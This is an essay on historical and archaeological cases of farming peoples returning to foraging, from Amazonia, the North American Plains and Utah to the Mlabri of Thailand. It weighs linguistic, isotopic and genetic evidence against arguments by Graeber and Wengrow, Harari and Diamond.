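Graeber and Wengrow are mainly interested in the chiefs. People who lived under two kinds of authority every year could not easily have thought that either was the only possible one. They had already made seasonality part of their case in *Farewell to the 'childhood of man'* (2015), an article on ritual and the origins of inequality. The example carries less weight as evidence about giving up farming. Manioc can stay in the ground for some years, so a band could travel through the dry season and come back to harvest its crop without having stopped cultivating.

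Later ethnographers doubted that the alternation happened at all. In the 1970s David Price and Paul Aspelin argued that the Nambikwara had fairly permanent villages and well-established farming. In *Nambiquara 'Nomadism'*, Price (1991) also saw no reason to think that hunting trips followed the seasons or that a whole village left at once. He relied partly on the reports of Carnier, an early visitor who found the gardens reasonably well kept in the dry season, presumably because people were there to tend them. Price saw nothing in these reports to suggest that the Nambikwara lived differently in 1908 than in 1968.

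Freire Setz's fieldwork around 1980 fits this better than it fits Lévi-Strauss's account. She spent 74 days in each of two villages and recorded people bringing in fish, game, insects and honey in both the dry and the rainy season. But her findings cannot settle how the Nambikwara lived when Lévi-Strauss visited in 1938, because each village had only 30 to 40 inhabitants and the Nambikwara had suffered terribly since his visit. One group, the Mamaindê, had numbered an estimated 3,000 at the start of the century, and epidemics, massacres and wars had left about 50 by 1965.

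Price came to respect Lévi-Strauss's work on leadership, the part Graeber and Wengrow need most. Chiefs may well have behaved differently while travelling. But if only some households travelled, the whole society did not switch between two political systems each year.

Some Nambikwara may have given up their gardens under colonial pressure. Miners and people who had escaped slavery moved into their territory in the eighteenth century. According to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Allegories Of Wildness ~ The Cartography Of War And Peace*, southern groups hid their villages and gardens from armed settlers in remote places, and some may have stopped planting and lived by hunting and gathering. Their reputation as wanderers was thus partly accurate and partly a ruse to keep outsiders away. When a Brazilian telegraph expedition left gifts for the Nambikwara in the years after 1907, it received manioc in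 return, so at least some groups had gardens then, and any break in their farming was temporary.

The Carib-speaking peoples of the Guianas are closer to what Graeber and Wengrow mean by moving in and out of farming. *A perspectiva antineolítica abaixo do equador* describes Carib groups, past and present, that alternate between concentrated farming settlements and dispersed foraging. The strength of this example depends on how much of their food the gardens supply during the settled periods.

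### Farmers who became foragers

The anthropologist William Balée, who worked among the Ka'apor of eastern Amazonia, argued that several foraging peoples descend from farmers, a change he called agricultural regression. His main example was the Guajá, neighbours of the Ka'apor who grew no crops when Brazilian officials began contacting them in the 1970s. Scholars had often assumed that such people had always foraged.

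The Sirionó of eastern Bolivia became the best-known example of a people thought to have survived from an age before farming. Allan Holmberg, who lived with them in the early 1940s, portrayed them in *Nomads of the Long Bow* (1950) as hungry, constantly on the move and among the simplest societies in the world. He also recorded that they planted small plots of maize, manioc and other crops, so they had not entirely given up cultivation.

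Language is the main evidence for regression. The Guajá and the Sirionó both speak Tupi-Guarani languages. By comparing the family's living languages, linguists have reconstructed words from their common ancestor, including names for maize and manioc, so its speakers evidently knew these crops. A particular foraging people's word for maize can also be evidence. If it shows the regular sound changes of their own language, they probably inherited it, whereas a recent loan would sound more like the neighbours' word.

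But the Guajá could instead descend from foragers who learned a Tupi-Guarani language from farming neighbours, in which case their ancestors would never have farmed. Genetic tests might help to decide between the two histories, and researchers have used them to study a similar question about the Mlabri of Southeast Asia. An inherited crop name is also weak evidence of how much of the crop people ate.

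A second clue is that the Guajá relied heavily on the nuts of the babassu palm, which grows thickly where people have cleared and burned the land. Balée concluded that they were living partly off the abandoned gardens of farmers. Fausto and Neves cite his work to support the wider point that present-day Amazonians use forests that earlier people managed. This evidence shows that farmers once lived in these places, but not that they were the foragers' ancestors.

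Oral history can document a people's move away from farming when the change is recent. The Parakanã, another Tupi-Guarani people in Brazil, split into two blocs around the end of the nineteenth century. Fausto reconstructed from their recollections that the eastern bloc kept its gardens, while the western bloc moved about more and gradually stopped planting. Because the two blocs had been one people, this is a much better established case of reversal than the Guajá. It also suggests that outside pressure was not the whole cause, since both blocs lived near an advancing frontier and only one gave up its gardens.

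Epidemics of smallpox and influenza killed most of the Sirionó in the 1920s, while cattle ranchers were taking their land and soldiers were hunting them down. The people Holmberg met were refugees. The Guajá probably fled too. Researchers think they once lived further west and moved in the nineteenth century to escape colonial expansion and fighting.

People who fled could be forced to stop farming. Clearings are visible, and a family waiting for its harvest is easy to find. Maize ripens in a few months, but bitter manioc takes most of a year, and people must remove its poison before eating it. Manioc cuttings also do not keep for long. A small band that fled without them, and had no friendly neighbours to supply more, would have lost the crop even if it wanted to keep planting.

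The Sirionó therefore nearly gave up farming because they were fleeing, the Guajá very probably did so for the same reason, and any Nambikwara who stopped planting did so in hiding. Only the western Parakanã seem to have had much choice, and they made it on a violent frontier. All these groups were small, and the Sirionó had just lost most of their people. The cases therefore don't count against Harari's argument about large populations, but they do count against the stronger claim that farmers can never go back. The reversals lasted decades or perhaps a few centuries, and they generally ended when governments or missionaries settled the foragers, who then took up crops again.

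### Maize on the Bolivian savannah

One Amazonian society did come to depend on a grain. The Casarabe culture occupied about 4,500 square kilometres of the Llanos de Mojos between AD 500 and 1400. Its people built at least 189 large mounds and joined them with nearly 1,000 kilometres of canals and causeways. In *Maize monoculture supported pre-Columbian urbanism in southwestern Amazonia*, Lombardo, Hilbert and colleagues (2025) found that these people relied on maize. Neves, who had written seven years earlier that there was very little evidence of intensive farming in Amazonia, was a member of the team.

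The savannah floods in the rainy season and dries out afterwards. The Casarabe people dug canals to drain it, now about 4 to 14 metres wide. Elsewhere they dug clusters of ponds, 10 to 100 metres across, that held water into the dry season. They probably planted maize along the canal banks in the wet months and around the ponds in the dry months, which would have given them at least two harvests a year.

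Lombardo and colleagues examined phytoliths in 178 samples from 18 soil profiles. They found maize in nearly all the canal profiles and both ponds they sampled, with only scattered traces of squash, manioc and other crops. Four pits in the nearby forest contained no crops or charcoal, so people had not cleared the forest by burning. The term "monoculture" may be slightly too strong, because some kinds of squash don't produce recognisable phytoliths and the mounds contain remains of manioc, peanuts and yams. But maize was clearly the main field crop.

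Carbon in human bones confirms that people relied on maize. Maize takes up carbon differently from nearly all other Amazonian food plants, so people who eat a lot of it have more of the heavy isotope carbon-13 in their bones. Hermenegildo and colleagues measured this in 86 people from two Casarabe mounds. The values are negative, and those closer to zero indicate more maize. Deer and tapir, which ate forest plants, averaged −20.5 parts per thousand. The people of AD 700–800 averaged −10.2, about the same as Maya maize farmers in Guatemala, so this was agriculture in the strict sense. The villagers also fed maize to muscovy ducks from about AD 800 and were keeping them by about 1100, an exception to Fausto and Neves's statement that Amazonians did not raise animals before the European conquest.

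People then ate somewhat less maize. The average fell to −12.3 between AD 800 and 1100 and to −12.9 by 1350–1400, and at one of the mounds the density of charred maize halved. Nitrogen isotopes, which reflect how much animal protein people ate, did not change significantly, so other plants probably made up most of the difference. Hermenegildo and colleagues suggest that people either grew a wider range of foods or traded more with the forests to the east, but they have not tested either idea. The earliest average comes from only ten people. The villagers still depended on maize at the end of this period, when their values were much closer to those of the maize-fed ducks, at −10.3, than to those of the deer.

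Eventually the farming system ended. Silt has filled the canals, in places by about 80 centimetres, and forest has spread over much of the drainage network. Ranchers now graze cattle on the savannah, and some of the old fields grow Asian rice. Archaeologists usually date the end of the Casarabe culture to about 1400, too early for European diseases to have caused it. But Lombardo and colleagues found that people were using one of the ponds at some time between about 1250 and 1550, so some farmers may have carried on until Europeans reached South America.

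Intensive maize farming thus disappeared from the region, but it is not known whether the farmers' descendants died, moved away, or stayed and returned to small gardens and wild food. Burials from after 1400 could help to show which happened. Colonial accounts mention domesticated ducks in the Llanos de Mojos, so farming of some kind survived nearby. Holmberg's Sirionó later lived and hunted among the mounds in this part of Bolivia, but they may not be descended from the people who built them. Their language belongs to a family that spread across much of lowland South America, so their ancestors may have come from elsewhere.

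## North America, where some farming peoples turned to hunting

The evidence that farmers in Amazonia became foragers comes mostly from crop names, palm groves and memory. On the Great Plains, one such change happened late enough for European traders to describe it. Güldemann, McConvell and Rhodes, in *Hunter-Gatherer Anthropology and Language*, think arguments about the Neolithic would benefit from a serious look at North America. Agriculture was still spreading there when Europeans arrived, and some peoples were abandoning it while others took it up.

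### The Cheyenne

In the late seventeenth century the Cheyenne lived in what is now Minnesota. They moved west during the eighteenth century and built villages of earth lodges, large timber houses covered with soil, beside fields of maize. In 1938 the archaeologist William Duncan Strong excavated one of these villages, the Biesterfeldt site on the Sheyenne River in North Dakota. It had about sixty lodges inside a defensive ditch. The site contained horse bones as well as maize, so its people already had horses while they were farming.

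Another village stood on the Porcupine river, near the Missouri. According to a Sioux tradition, recorded in an older account that Access Genealogy reproduces, the Cheyenne founded it about a hundred years before "the stars fell", meaning the meteor storm of 1833. They planted maize on the rising ground to the west and on the river flats, stayed for fifty years or more, and then moved to the Grand River. Yellow Lodge, a Yankton Sioux who later farmed the site, had often ploughed up pottery there. The date is approximate and the tradition comes from the Cheyenne's neighbours, but it puts the move in the 1780s or somewhat later, which fits the written evidence.

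French accounts from around 1800 describe Cheyenne who followed the bison for most of the year but still planted maize and tobacco and came back in autumn to harvest them. When the American explorers Lewis and Clark travelled up the Missouri in 1804, they passed empty Cheyenne villages, and the Cheyenne were living mainly by hunting further west. Within another generation or so they had largely stopped planting. The whole change took two or three generations, and partway through it people farmed and hunted by season, much as Graeber and Wengrow imagine early cultivators did.

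War was one reason to leave the villages. The Ojibwe to the east got guns from European traders before the Cheyenne did. The fur trader David Thompson wrote down an Ojibwe chief's story of burning a Cheyenne village after most of its people had gone off to hunt. Historians often identify that village with Biesterfeldt, where Strong found burned lodges. Another danger was smallpox, which swept the northern Plains in the early 1780s and did most damage where people lived close together.

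Horses made hunting a much better alternative to farming. Hunters on foot had to stalk bison or drive them over a cliff or into a trap, and had only dogs to carry their goods. Mounted hunters could find a herd, chase it and follow it for months, bringing their tents and dried meat.

The Cheyenne went on eating maize after they stopped growing it. They took meat, hides and horses to the Arikara, who farmed along the Missouri, and brought back maize and European goods. Hunters could therefore live without farming partly because other people still farmed.

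The Cheyenne numbered only a few thousand and may have farmed in villages for little more than a century, so they had less to undo than a people who had farmed for much longer. But they did turn from farming to hunting, and nobody seriously doubts that the hunters of 1830 descended from the villagers of 1750. Mounted hunting lasted until the 1870s, when commercial hunters were destroying the bison herds and the United States Army was forcing the Cheyenne onto reservations, where officials told them to farm.

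### The Crow, the Mandan and the Hidatsa

The Crow left farming earlier, and there is less evidence of how they did it. Their language is so close to that of the Hidatsa, village farmers on the Missouri in North Dakota, that the two must once have been one people. In a Crow tradition, two brothers fasted and had visions. One received maize, and his followers became the Hidatsa, while the other received the seeds of a sacred tobacco, and his followers went west and became the Crow. The Crow kept planting that tobacco for ceremonies after they stopped growing food.

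Estimates for when the Crow split from the Hidatsa range from the fifteenth century to the seventeenth, and different bands may have left at different times. The Hagen site, a village near Glendive in eastern Montana, has pottery like that of the Missouri villages and hoes made from bison shoulder blades, but only one clear earth lodge. Many archaeologists think its people were ancestors of the Crow who were still gardening on their way west. If so, the move began before horses were common on the northern Plains, so horses cannot have caused it.

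Herrmann, Nathan and colleagues worked with the Crow on a joint project that describes oral traditions celebrating centuries of bison hunting along Grapevine Creek, whose Crow name means "Place Where Men Pack Meat". These traditions are consistent with the Crow having begun to live mainly by hunting early on, but they do not explain why the Crow gave up their fields.

People had lived by hunting bison on the Plains long before that. The archaeologist Bamforth describes mobile hunters who persisted across much of the region while farmers lived there in settlements ranging from hamlets to towns of thousands. Anyone who left a farming village therefore had neighbours who already knew how to live by hunting, and could trade with them or marry into their bands.

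The Mandan and the Hidatsa had the same grassland, bison and horses, but they kept farming. Women grew maize, beans, squash and sunflowers in the soft soil of the river bottoms. In summer, once the young maize could be left alone, much of the village went on a bison hunt and returned for the harvest. In winter, families moved to sheltered woods by the river. Both peoples combined farming and hunting in this way for centuries without becoming full-time hunters.

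The Mandan also kept farming when few of them were left. Smallpox killed most of them in the 1780s, and an epidemic in 1837 left perhaps 150 alive out of about 1,600. There were easily enough bison to feed the survivors, but they joined the Hidatsa, and in 1845 the two peoples built a new village and planted again. Buffalo Bird Woman, a Hidatsa born around 1839, later described her family's gardening methods to the anthropologist Gilbert Wilson in enough detail that readers still use them.

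One reason may be that the Mandan and Hidatsa gained more from farming than the Cheyenne did. Hunters came to their villages to trade for maize, so the villagers would have lost trade as well as food by leaving. Leaving was also dangerous. Güldemann and colleagues describe how the Dakota, who were mainly bison hunters when Europeans first met them, tried to expand west of the Missouri once they had horses. The farmers there held them back until smallpox had seriously weakened the Arikara and killed a large part of the Mandan. After that, a few hundred survivors were safer behind a palisade than in a camp on open grassland.

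This history also conflicts with Diamond's picture of numerous farmers driving out scattered hunters, because on the northern Plains it was the hunters who expanded. Their horses gave them the advantage in open country, and the farmers' dense villages made them more vulnerable to smallpox. But Europeans had brought both horses and smallpox, so we cannot infer from the Plains what usually happened when foragers met farmers in the Neolithic.

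### The Fremont of Utah

Archaeologists use the name Fremont for people who grew maize across most of Utah from about 2,000 years ago until around AD 1300. They lived in pithouses, dug partly into the ground, and made painted and corrugated pottery. No single trait marks all of them, and they may not have thought of themselves as one people. *The Fremont Frontier* (Vernon, Yaworsky and colleagues 2024) reports a growing consensus that they arose from a mixture of farmers who moved up from the Southwest and local foragers.

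How much maize the Fremont ate depended on where and when they lived. Vernon and colleagues cite isotope measurements from a small number of burials, which suggest that maize supplied 75 to 80 per cent of the diet in western Utah, as much as among the Pueblo farmers of the San Juan Basin to the south-east. In *Multidecadal Climate Variability and the Florescence of Fremont Societies in Eastern Utah*, Finley, Robinson and colleagues (2019) describe people in the Uinta Basin of north-eastern Utah as foragers who added some crops to their way of life between AD 300 and 1300. They think people there first took up crops as insurance against droughts, which tended to return about every thirty years. When rainfall became steadier, between about AD 750 and 1050, people grew more maize, increased in number and gathered in pithouse villages.

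The most detailed evidence comes from burials in the marshes on the eastern shore of the Great Salt Lake. *Climate and Diet in Fremont Prehistory* (Coltrain and Leavitt 2002) traces changes in diet using carbon and nitrogen isotopes in the bones. People there ate more and more maize between AD 400 and 850. Over the next three centuries, their diets diverged. Men ate differently from women, and men's diets were related to their grave goods, so status affected diet. After 1150, people returned to wild food.

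This is close to what we would expect to see if the same people gave up farming. For three centuries between the maize eaters and the foragers, some members of the same communities farmed while others foraged at least part of the time. There would be no such period if foragers had simply replaced the farmers. The marsh also provided fish, water birds and edible plants such as cattail in one place, an alternative to farming that most of Utah lacked.

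Giving up maize may have improved some people's health. According to Archaeology Magazine's *Fremont Health and Diet* (2013), a researcher named Riley compared food remains in ancient human waste with the condition of Fremont teeth and skeletons. He concluded that those who ate the most maize were probably the least healthy. This agrees with Diamond's claim that farming made people worse off, though some of the Fremont were able to stop.

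### Drought, migration or replacement

Maize needs warmth and water, but in Utah the valley floors are hot and dry, and the mountains are wet and cold. Vernon and colleagues divided western Utah into 183 watersheds and estimated the usual conditions in each during the Fremont period. Maize could have had enough warmth in 159 watersheds and enough rain in 98, but only 74 had both. Farmers therefore settled in a thin band along the lower mountain slopes, and nearly all had to irrigate or manage water in some other way.

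Vernon and colleagues, following an earlier proposal by Lindsay, think that changes in climate separated the warm zone from the wet zone. During the Medieval Warm Period, summer rains reached further north and the zones overlapped more. A severe drought came at the end of the thirteenth century, and farmers had little chance to recover in the colder centuries that followed. By then the good land was probably crowded. Desert surrounded each farming area, so people who lost a harvest had few places to go. Their large numbers had made them more vulnerable to a bad climate, as in Harari's account of the trap, but here failed harvests led to abandonment.

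The dates do not all fit one drought. Foragers replaced maize eaters near the Great Salt Lake after AD 1150, more than a century before the great drought. The archaeologist Joel Janetski told Utah Stories that the area lost its summer rains after about 1150, which would explain the early date. *Evidence for a winter-snowpack derived water source for the Fremont maize farmers* (Hart, Brenner-Coltrain and colleagues, 2021) reports that people grew maize in a meadow in Range Creek Canyon, in eastern Utah, between about 750 and 1150. The loss of summer rain explains the end of maize growing there less well if the farmers relied on melted winter snow. Several local failures over 150 years look more likely than a single collapse.

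Many archaeologists think instead that the ancestors of the Ute, Shoshone and Paiute spread across the region late and replaced the Fremont. These peoples speak Numic languages and lived mostly by foraging when Europeans reached Utah. Utah History to Go's *The Late Prehistoric Millennium* points to baskets as evidence, because basketmaking takes years to learn and tends to follow family traditions. Fremont farmers and the foragers of eastern Nevada made similar baskets, and Numic baskets are very different. Arrowheads are much poorer evidence, because new styles spread across dozens of language groups.

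Ancient DNA has not settled the matter. *Ancient Mitochondrial DNA Evidence for Prehistoric Population Movement* (2004) finds significant differences between the maternal lineages of ancient burials in western Nevada and those of living Native Americans, as expected if Numic speakers had replaced earlier inhabitants. But western Nevada lies far outside the Fremont area. *Ancient DNA analysis of Fremont Amerindians of the Great Salt Lake Wetlands* (1996) covers 47 people from the marshes and finds none with haplogroup A, a maternal lineage common among Native Americans as a whole. Because there are only four broad lineages to compare, this result cannot show whether the marsh people left descendants in the area.

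Other groups were also moving. Yanicki (2019) studied sites on Promontory Point, on the Great Salt Lake, where small bands of Fremont people and of the Promontory culture lived close together in the mid-thirteenth century. Some archaeologists connect the Promontory people with the ancestors of the Apache and Navajo. The Promontory people lived there during a brief boom in communal bison hunting, so local Fremont families had bison nearby and neighbours who hunted them.

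Some scholars who work with Numic traditions reject the idea of a late arrival. They point out that these peoples have no memory of a conquest or an earlier homeland, and that their neighbours do not remember being conquered by them. Some Numic speakers also grew maize. Spanish friars travelling through southern Utah in 1776 saw small irrigated maize fields that belonged to Paiutes.

Drought and replacement could both have happened. *Non-linguistic Conditions for Causativization as a Linguistic Attractor*, a study of verbs in many languages, puts the Numic spread after a drought had destroyed the region's farming economy. In that case the newcomers entered land that farmers had already left or stopped farming. The marsh burials are good evidence that some Fremont people gave up maize themselves. For the rest of Utah, the evidence shows that the region went from farming to foraging, but the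 farmers may have died, moved south or become foragers.

### Did the ancestors of the Shoshone give up maize?

A larger reversal may have happened earlier. The Shoshone and Paiute speak Numic languages, which belong to the Uto-Aztecan family, as do Hopi in Arizona and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. Bellwood has proposed that the family spread north from Mexico with migrating maize farmers. If he is right, the ancestors of the Shoshone and Paiute were once farmers. *Cultural transmission and ecological opportunity jointly shaped global patterns* (Vilela, Fristoe and colleagues, 2020) cites a volume Bellwood co-edited for the suggestion that some Uto-Aztecan peoples cut back on maize in dry country until they relied almost completely on wild food. Bellwood compared farming to crossing the Rubicon, but his proposal may require one of the largest known returns from farming to wild food.

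Linguists test whether Uto-Aztecan foragers gave up farming by looking for farming words that the whole language family inherited. Jane Hill argued that such words exist and that the ancestral speakers grew maize. *The Historical Linguistics of Uto-Aztecan Agriculture* (2012) reanalyses the vocabulary and finds inherited farming words only in the southern branch, whose speakers probably began to grow maize near the border of Arizona and Sonora about 4,000 years ago. The northern branch had already separated by then, so on this view its foragers had not given up maize farming.

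Missing maize words are not conclusive, because a people who stop growing a crop can also lose its name. The Hopi are the main long-established farmers in the northern branch, so much of the test depends on whether their maize words match southern ones by inheritance or by chance. The word comparison therefore needs support from other evidence.

*The impact of the diffusion of maize to the southwestern United States* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2009) reports that maize from five sites in Arizona and New Mexico dates to before 2000 BC, too early for settled Mexican villagers to have brought it. Gayle Fritz, an archaeobotanist on the research team, said that no artefacts point to incoming farmers and that local traditions continued. People near Tucson also built irrigation works before anyone is known to have done so south of the border. Fritz's team concludes that local foragers adopted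 the crop.

*A recent northern origin for the Uto-Aztecan family* (2023) statistically compares basic vocabulary from 34 Uto-Aztecan varieties. It estimates that their common ancestor was spoken about 4,100 years ago, probably near southern California, by people who lived by gathering and grew no cereals. Fritz's team would put the ancestral speakers several thousand years earlier, but agrees that they were not farmers.

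Genetic evidence supports a migration from the south, but not one that brought maize. *Genetic Continuity and Change Among the Indigenous Peoples of California* finds that ancestry related to that of Uto-Aztecan speakers in north-western Mexico spread into southern and central California between about 5,200 and 2,000 years ago. One person buried in central California around 5,200 years ago already had about 38 per cent ancestry of this kind. Archaeology Magazine notes that this migration may have begun about a thousand years before maize farmers are supposed to have come north. Genes do not show what language people spoke, but the finding removes much of the reason to link a northward migration with farming. The ancestors of the Shoshone probably never farmed, so they are a poor example of reversal.

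### The lost crops of the eastern woodlands

People in the river valleys between the Appalachians and the Great Plains domesticated several local plants: a native squash and the sunflower by about 2700 BC, sumpweed by about 2400 BC and goosefoot by about 1800 BC. Goosefoot, a relative of quinoa, has small starchy seeds, and sumpweed, a marsh plant, has oily ones. Later farmers also relied on maygrass, little barley and erect knotweed.

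Archaeologists recognised these crops partly from seeds preserved in dry rock shelters in Kentucky and the Ozarks. Domesticated goosefoot has a much thinner seed coat than the wild plant, so it sprouts soon after sowing. Over the centuries, sumpweed seeds became around twice as long as those of the wild plant.

Most of these plants are no longer crops, though sunflower and squash are still grown. Maize had become a major food in the central Mississippi valley by about AD 1000, and for a time farmers grew the native seeds beside it. Over the following centuries, native seeds became less common in the remains of cooking and storage. Some people still grew them quite late. In the 1720s the French settler Le Page du Pratz watched the Natchez of the lower Mississippi scatter a small grain on river sandbanks and cover it with their feet. Botanists think it was probably goosefoot.

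Farmers probably dropped the small-seeded crops because maize gave more food for the same work. An ear of maize is quick to pick, while small seeds must be stripped, dried and winnowed. Beans, which became common in the region around AD 1300, supplied protein and may have removed another reason to keep the old crops. But at Dickson Mounds, people's health worsened after they switched to intensive maize growing.

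People in the eastern woodlands had grown goosefoot for some 3,000 years before they replaced it with maize, a more productive grain. They reversed one kind of cultivation but came to depend more on fields, whereas people in Britain who gave up cereals turned to cattle and hazelnuts. Woodland farmers could plant maize in the same ground, so they needed no open land, game or fall in population to make the change.

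Giving up sumpweed and eastern goosefoot turned out to be harder to undo than the farmers could have known. The domesticated forms died out when people stopped sowing them, and only their wild relatives remain. Anyone who now wants to grow these crops has to start again from the wild plants, as a few researchers are doing.

### Cahokia

Cahokia, across the Mississippi from present-day St Louis, was the largest maize-farming town north of Mexico. It expanded rapidly around AD 1050, and most estimates of its peak population range from 10,000 to 20,000. Its people built more than a hundred earthen mounds, the largest about 30 metres high. The population fell from the late twelfth century, and by about 1400 hardly anyone lived there. Archaeologists have proposed drought, river floods, war and political breakdown as causes, but have not agreed on any of them.

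Graeber and Wengrow treat the departure from Cahokia as a rejection of its rulers. That is possible, since people built a defensive wall around the centre as the town declined, and nobody in the region built anything on that scale again. It would be evidence that people could leave a powerful hierarchy, but little evidence that they could leave agriculture. Maize farming continued in towns across the South-east and along the Missouri, and the Osage and other peoples who trace their history to the area were farmers who also hunted bison. When French missionaries reached the Illinois country in the 1670s, they found villages with large maize fields.

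People abandoned Cahokia but kept growing maize, its main crop. Families could leave even though they had no horses and too little game to replace the harvest. They needed seed maize and good soil elsewhere, which was plentiful in the river valleys.

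## The Mlabri and the Chatham Islanders, small groups who left farming

The people who left Cahokia could plant maize elsewhere, but some smaller groups seem to have given up crops almost entirely. The Mlabri are foragers in the mountains of Thailand and Laos, and the Moriori are the people of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. The Moriori's ancestors certainly farmed, since all Polynesians descend from people who carried crops from island to island. It is much harder to show that the Mlabri's ancestors did, and geneticists have looked for evidence in the DNA of living people.

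### How few people founded the Mlabri

Most estimates put the Mlabri at about 300 people, though some are nearer 100. Until recently they moved through the high forest, hunting, gathering and occasionally bartering with villagers. They left their shelters of bamboo and banana leaves after a few days, when the leaves turned yellow, so Thais called them the "spirits of the yellow leaves". Because all the other hill peoples of northern Thailand farm, some researchers thought the Mlabri descended from the Hoabinhians, who foraged across Southeast Asia before farming arrived.

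Oota, Pakendorf and colleagues (2005), in *Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group*, reached a different conclusion. They sequenced a short stretch of mitochondrial DNA from 58 Mlabri, leaving out known relatives, and all the sequences were identical. They knew of no other human population without variation in that stretch. They found four types of Y chromosome among 54 men. The four types formed two pairs, and the types in each pair differed by one small mutation. Six farming hill peoples were genetically much more varied on average.

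A population can have this little variety if it grew from a handful of founders, because descendants inherit only the types that the founders carried. To work out how few there were, Oota and colleagues supposed that the founders came from a people as varied as one of the six farming groups. If the mitochondrial types in that people have frequencies *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on, the chance that *n* women picked at random all carry the same type is

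*p*₁ⁿ + *p*₂ⁿ + *p*₃ⁿ + …

If four types are equally common, the chance that all the women in a group share a type is 1 in 4 for two women, 1 in 16 for three, and 1 in 64 for four.

Oota and colleagues estimated these chances with repeated random draws on a computer. When they used the variety found among the Akha, one of the farming peoples, two women matched in 243 of 1,000 draws. They give the chance for three women as only 0.7 per cent, and conclude that the founders included at most two unrelated women. These figures are inconsistent, because if two women match 24.3 per cent of the time, three must match at least 5.9 per cent of the time under the formula. If the figure for three is wrong, the limit for the Akha would be three or four women, which is still tiny. For the other farming peoples, they got limits of two or three women, and for men the limits ranged from three to six.

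Markers on the other chromosomes also point to a small founding group. When a population starts with very few people, the combinations of variants they happened to carry stay common among their descendants for generations. Oota and colleagues tested 36 pairs of unconnected markers and found eight associated in the Mlabri, when chance alone would produce about two.

The Mlabri could also have lost their genetic variety more slowly. A maternal line ends when a woman has no daughters, so a band that stays small for centuries may lose some of its founders' lines. Or a larger people could have shrunk to a few survivors, perhaps in an epidemic. Oota and colleagues accept that their data cannot distinguish such a collapse from a few people setting out on their own. If the larger people were foragers, the survivors would not have given up farming.

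Mutations accumulate at a roughly known rate, so a lack of variation also suggests a recent date. The median estimate for the last common ancestor is 770 years ago in the female line (range 250 to 4,270) and 490 years ago in the male line (range 170 to 1,290). After adding evidence from language, Oota and colleagues concluded that one female line and one to four male lines founded the Mlabri some 500 to 1,000 years ago.

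### Whether the founders farmed

Ancestry alone does not show how people lived, so Oota and colleagues compared the Mlabri with other foragers and with farmers. Foragers who have long lived apart from farmers, such as the !Kung of southern Africa and the Andaman Islanders, carry mitochondrial types that their farming neighbours lack. The Mlabri mitochondrial type, however, also occurs among farming hill peoples. Mlabri Y chromosomes match or nearly match others in the region, and at nine markers on other chromosomes the Mlabri had no variant that the farmers lacked. Oota and colleagues wrote that this evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the Mlabri descend from farmers.

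The Mlabri language is most closely related to Tin and Khmu, which are spoken in highland farming villages. The linguist Jørgen Rischel told Oota's team that Mlabri vocabulary and folklore show some old familiarity with farming. But foragers can adopt a neighbour's language, so speaking a language related to those of farmers doesn't prove that the Mlabri once farmed. The same problem arises with the Guajá in Amazonia. Mlabri grammar also has features foreign to its language family, so its speakers were probably once in close contact with people who spoke a very different language.

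The Tin Prai, a neighbouring farming people, say that several hundred years ago their villagers expelled two children and sent them downriver on a raft. The children escaped into the forest, lived off wild food and became the first Mlabri. This story closely matches the genetic evidence, but the Mlabri's own traditions describe a long history of foraging, according to *An Evolutionary Road Less Traveled* (2005), a summary that accompanied the research. Oota and colleagues think the founders may have turned to foraging because there were too few of them to farm.

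In *Comment on “Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group”* (2005), the sociologist Tony Waters objected that this treats farming and foraging as alternatives when most highlanders do both. The Khmu have traditionally combined gardens with wild food, he pointed out, and the Mlabri traded forest products for rice and scraps of cloth. He thought it just as likely that the Mlabri were skilled foragers who began trading with settled villagers some 600 years ago and kept doing so. He also criticised the choice of comparison groups, because the six farming peoples spoke languages of a different family and lived hundreds of kilometres to the west, and the Mlabri's actual neighbours were left out.

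In *Authors' Reply*, Stoneking, Pakendorf and Oota (2005) said that Waters had misread the comparison, because they had found the Mlabri to be genetically similar to the other hill peoples. They insisted that the Mlabri, unlike their neighbours, have never grown crops in recorded or oral history, which is slightly awkward for anyone arguing that the Mlabri's ancestors farmed. They also said that their data "only suggest" a return to foraging, a more cautious claim than the original paper's title makes, and agreed that someone should test the neighbours.

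*Genetic evidence supports linguistic affinity of Mlabri* (Xu, Kangwanpong and colleagues, 2010) compared more than 55,000 positions across the genome in people from 13 populations in Thailand, including the Hmong and the Htin, also called the Tin. The Mlabri were closest to the Htin in every analysis. Their branch also sat well inside the family tree of Asian populations, whereas an ancient and isolated foraging people should have branched off near the root. Xu and colleagues thought this favoured a farming origin, but wrote that their data could not settle whether the Mlabri had returned to foraging. If they had, they most likely came from the Htin.

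### Genetic evidence since 2018

Later studies used longer stretches of DNA and compared the Mlabri with more neighbouring peoples. Kutanan, Kampuansai and colleagues (2018), in *Contrasting maternal and paternal genetic variation of hunter-gatherer groups in Thailand*, read complete mitochondrial genomes from 18 Mlabri and found two types that differed at a single position. The Y chromosomes of ten men belonged to two lines, one close to a Htin subgroup and the other close to the Khmu and another Htin subgroup. They estimated that the group was founded within the past 1,000 years by one maternal and two paternal lines. The maternal line fits a Htin origin less well, because its closest relatives were among peoples of northeastern Thailand and not the Htin.

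Kutanan and colleagues also tested the Maniq, a group of about 250 foragers in southern Thailand. Unlike the Mlabri, the Maniq carry old lineages that resemble those of foragers in Malaysia, as expected if their ancestors had never belonged to the farming population. The samples were small (only four Maniq men), but the contrast makes it harder to argue that any small group of foragers would resemble the Mlabri genetically.

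In *Genetic diversity and ancestry of the Khmuic-speaking ethnic groups in Thailand*, Kampuansai, Wongkomonched and colleagues (2023) studied 81 people from villages of the Khmu and Htin, neighbours of the Mlabri. In their reconstruction, the Mlabri and Htin separated early from other peoples of the same language family, and both genetically resemble a Neolithic person buried in Laos. *Unraveling the mitochondrial phylogenetic landscape of Thailand reveals complex admixture* describes Neolithic people in the region as a mixture of local foragers and farmers from southern China, much like the Mlabri today. Some of the Mlabri's remote ancestors therefore almost certainly farmed. It is still unclear when their descendants stopped, which could have been long before the founding that Oota and colleagues dated.

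In *Exploring the genomic population structure and history of Austroasiatic speakers*, Yin, Gupta and colleagues found that Mlabri share exceptionally long stretches of DNA with each other, as close relatives do. The same model of ancestry fitted both the Mlabri and a group sampled as Lua, the Htin's own name for themselves. In replies to referees, published in Communications Biology's *Peer Review File*, Yin and colleagues say the shared DNA supports a recent origin from the Htin or a related group, but they base that conclusion partly on the 2005 study. Mark Stoneking worked on that study and on those of Kutanan and Yin, so their results are not fully independent.

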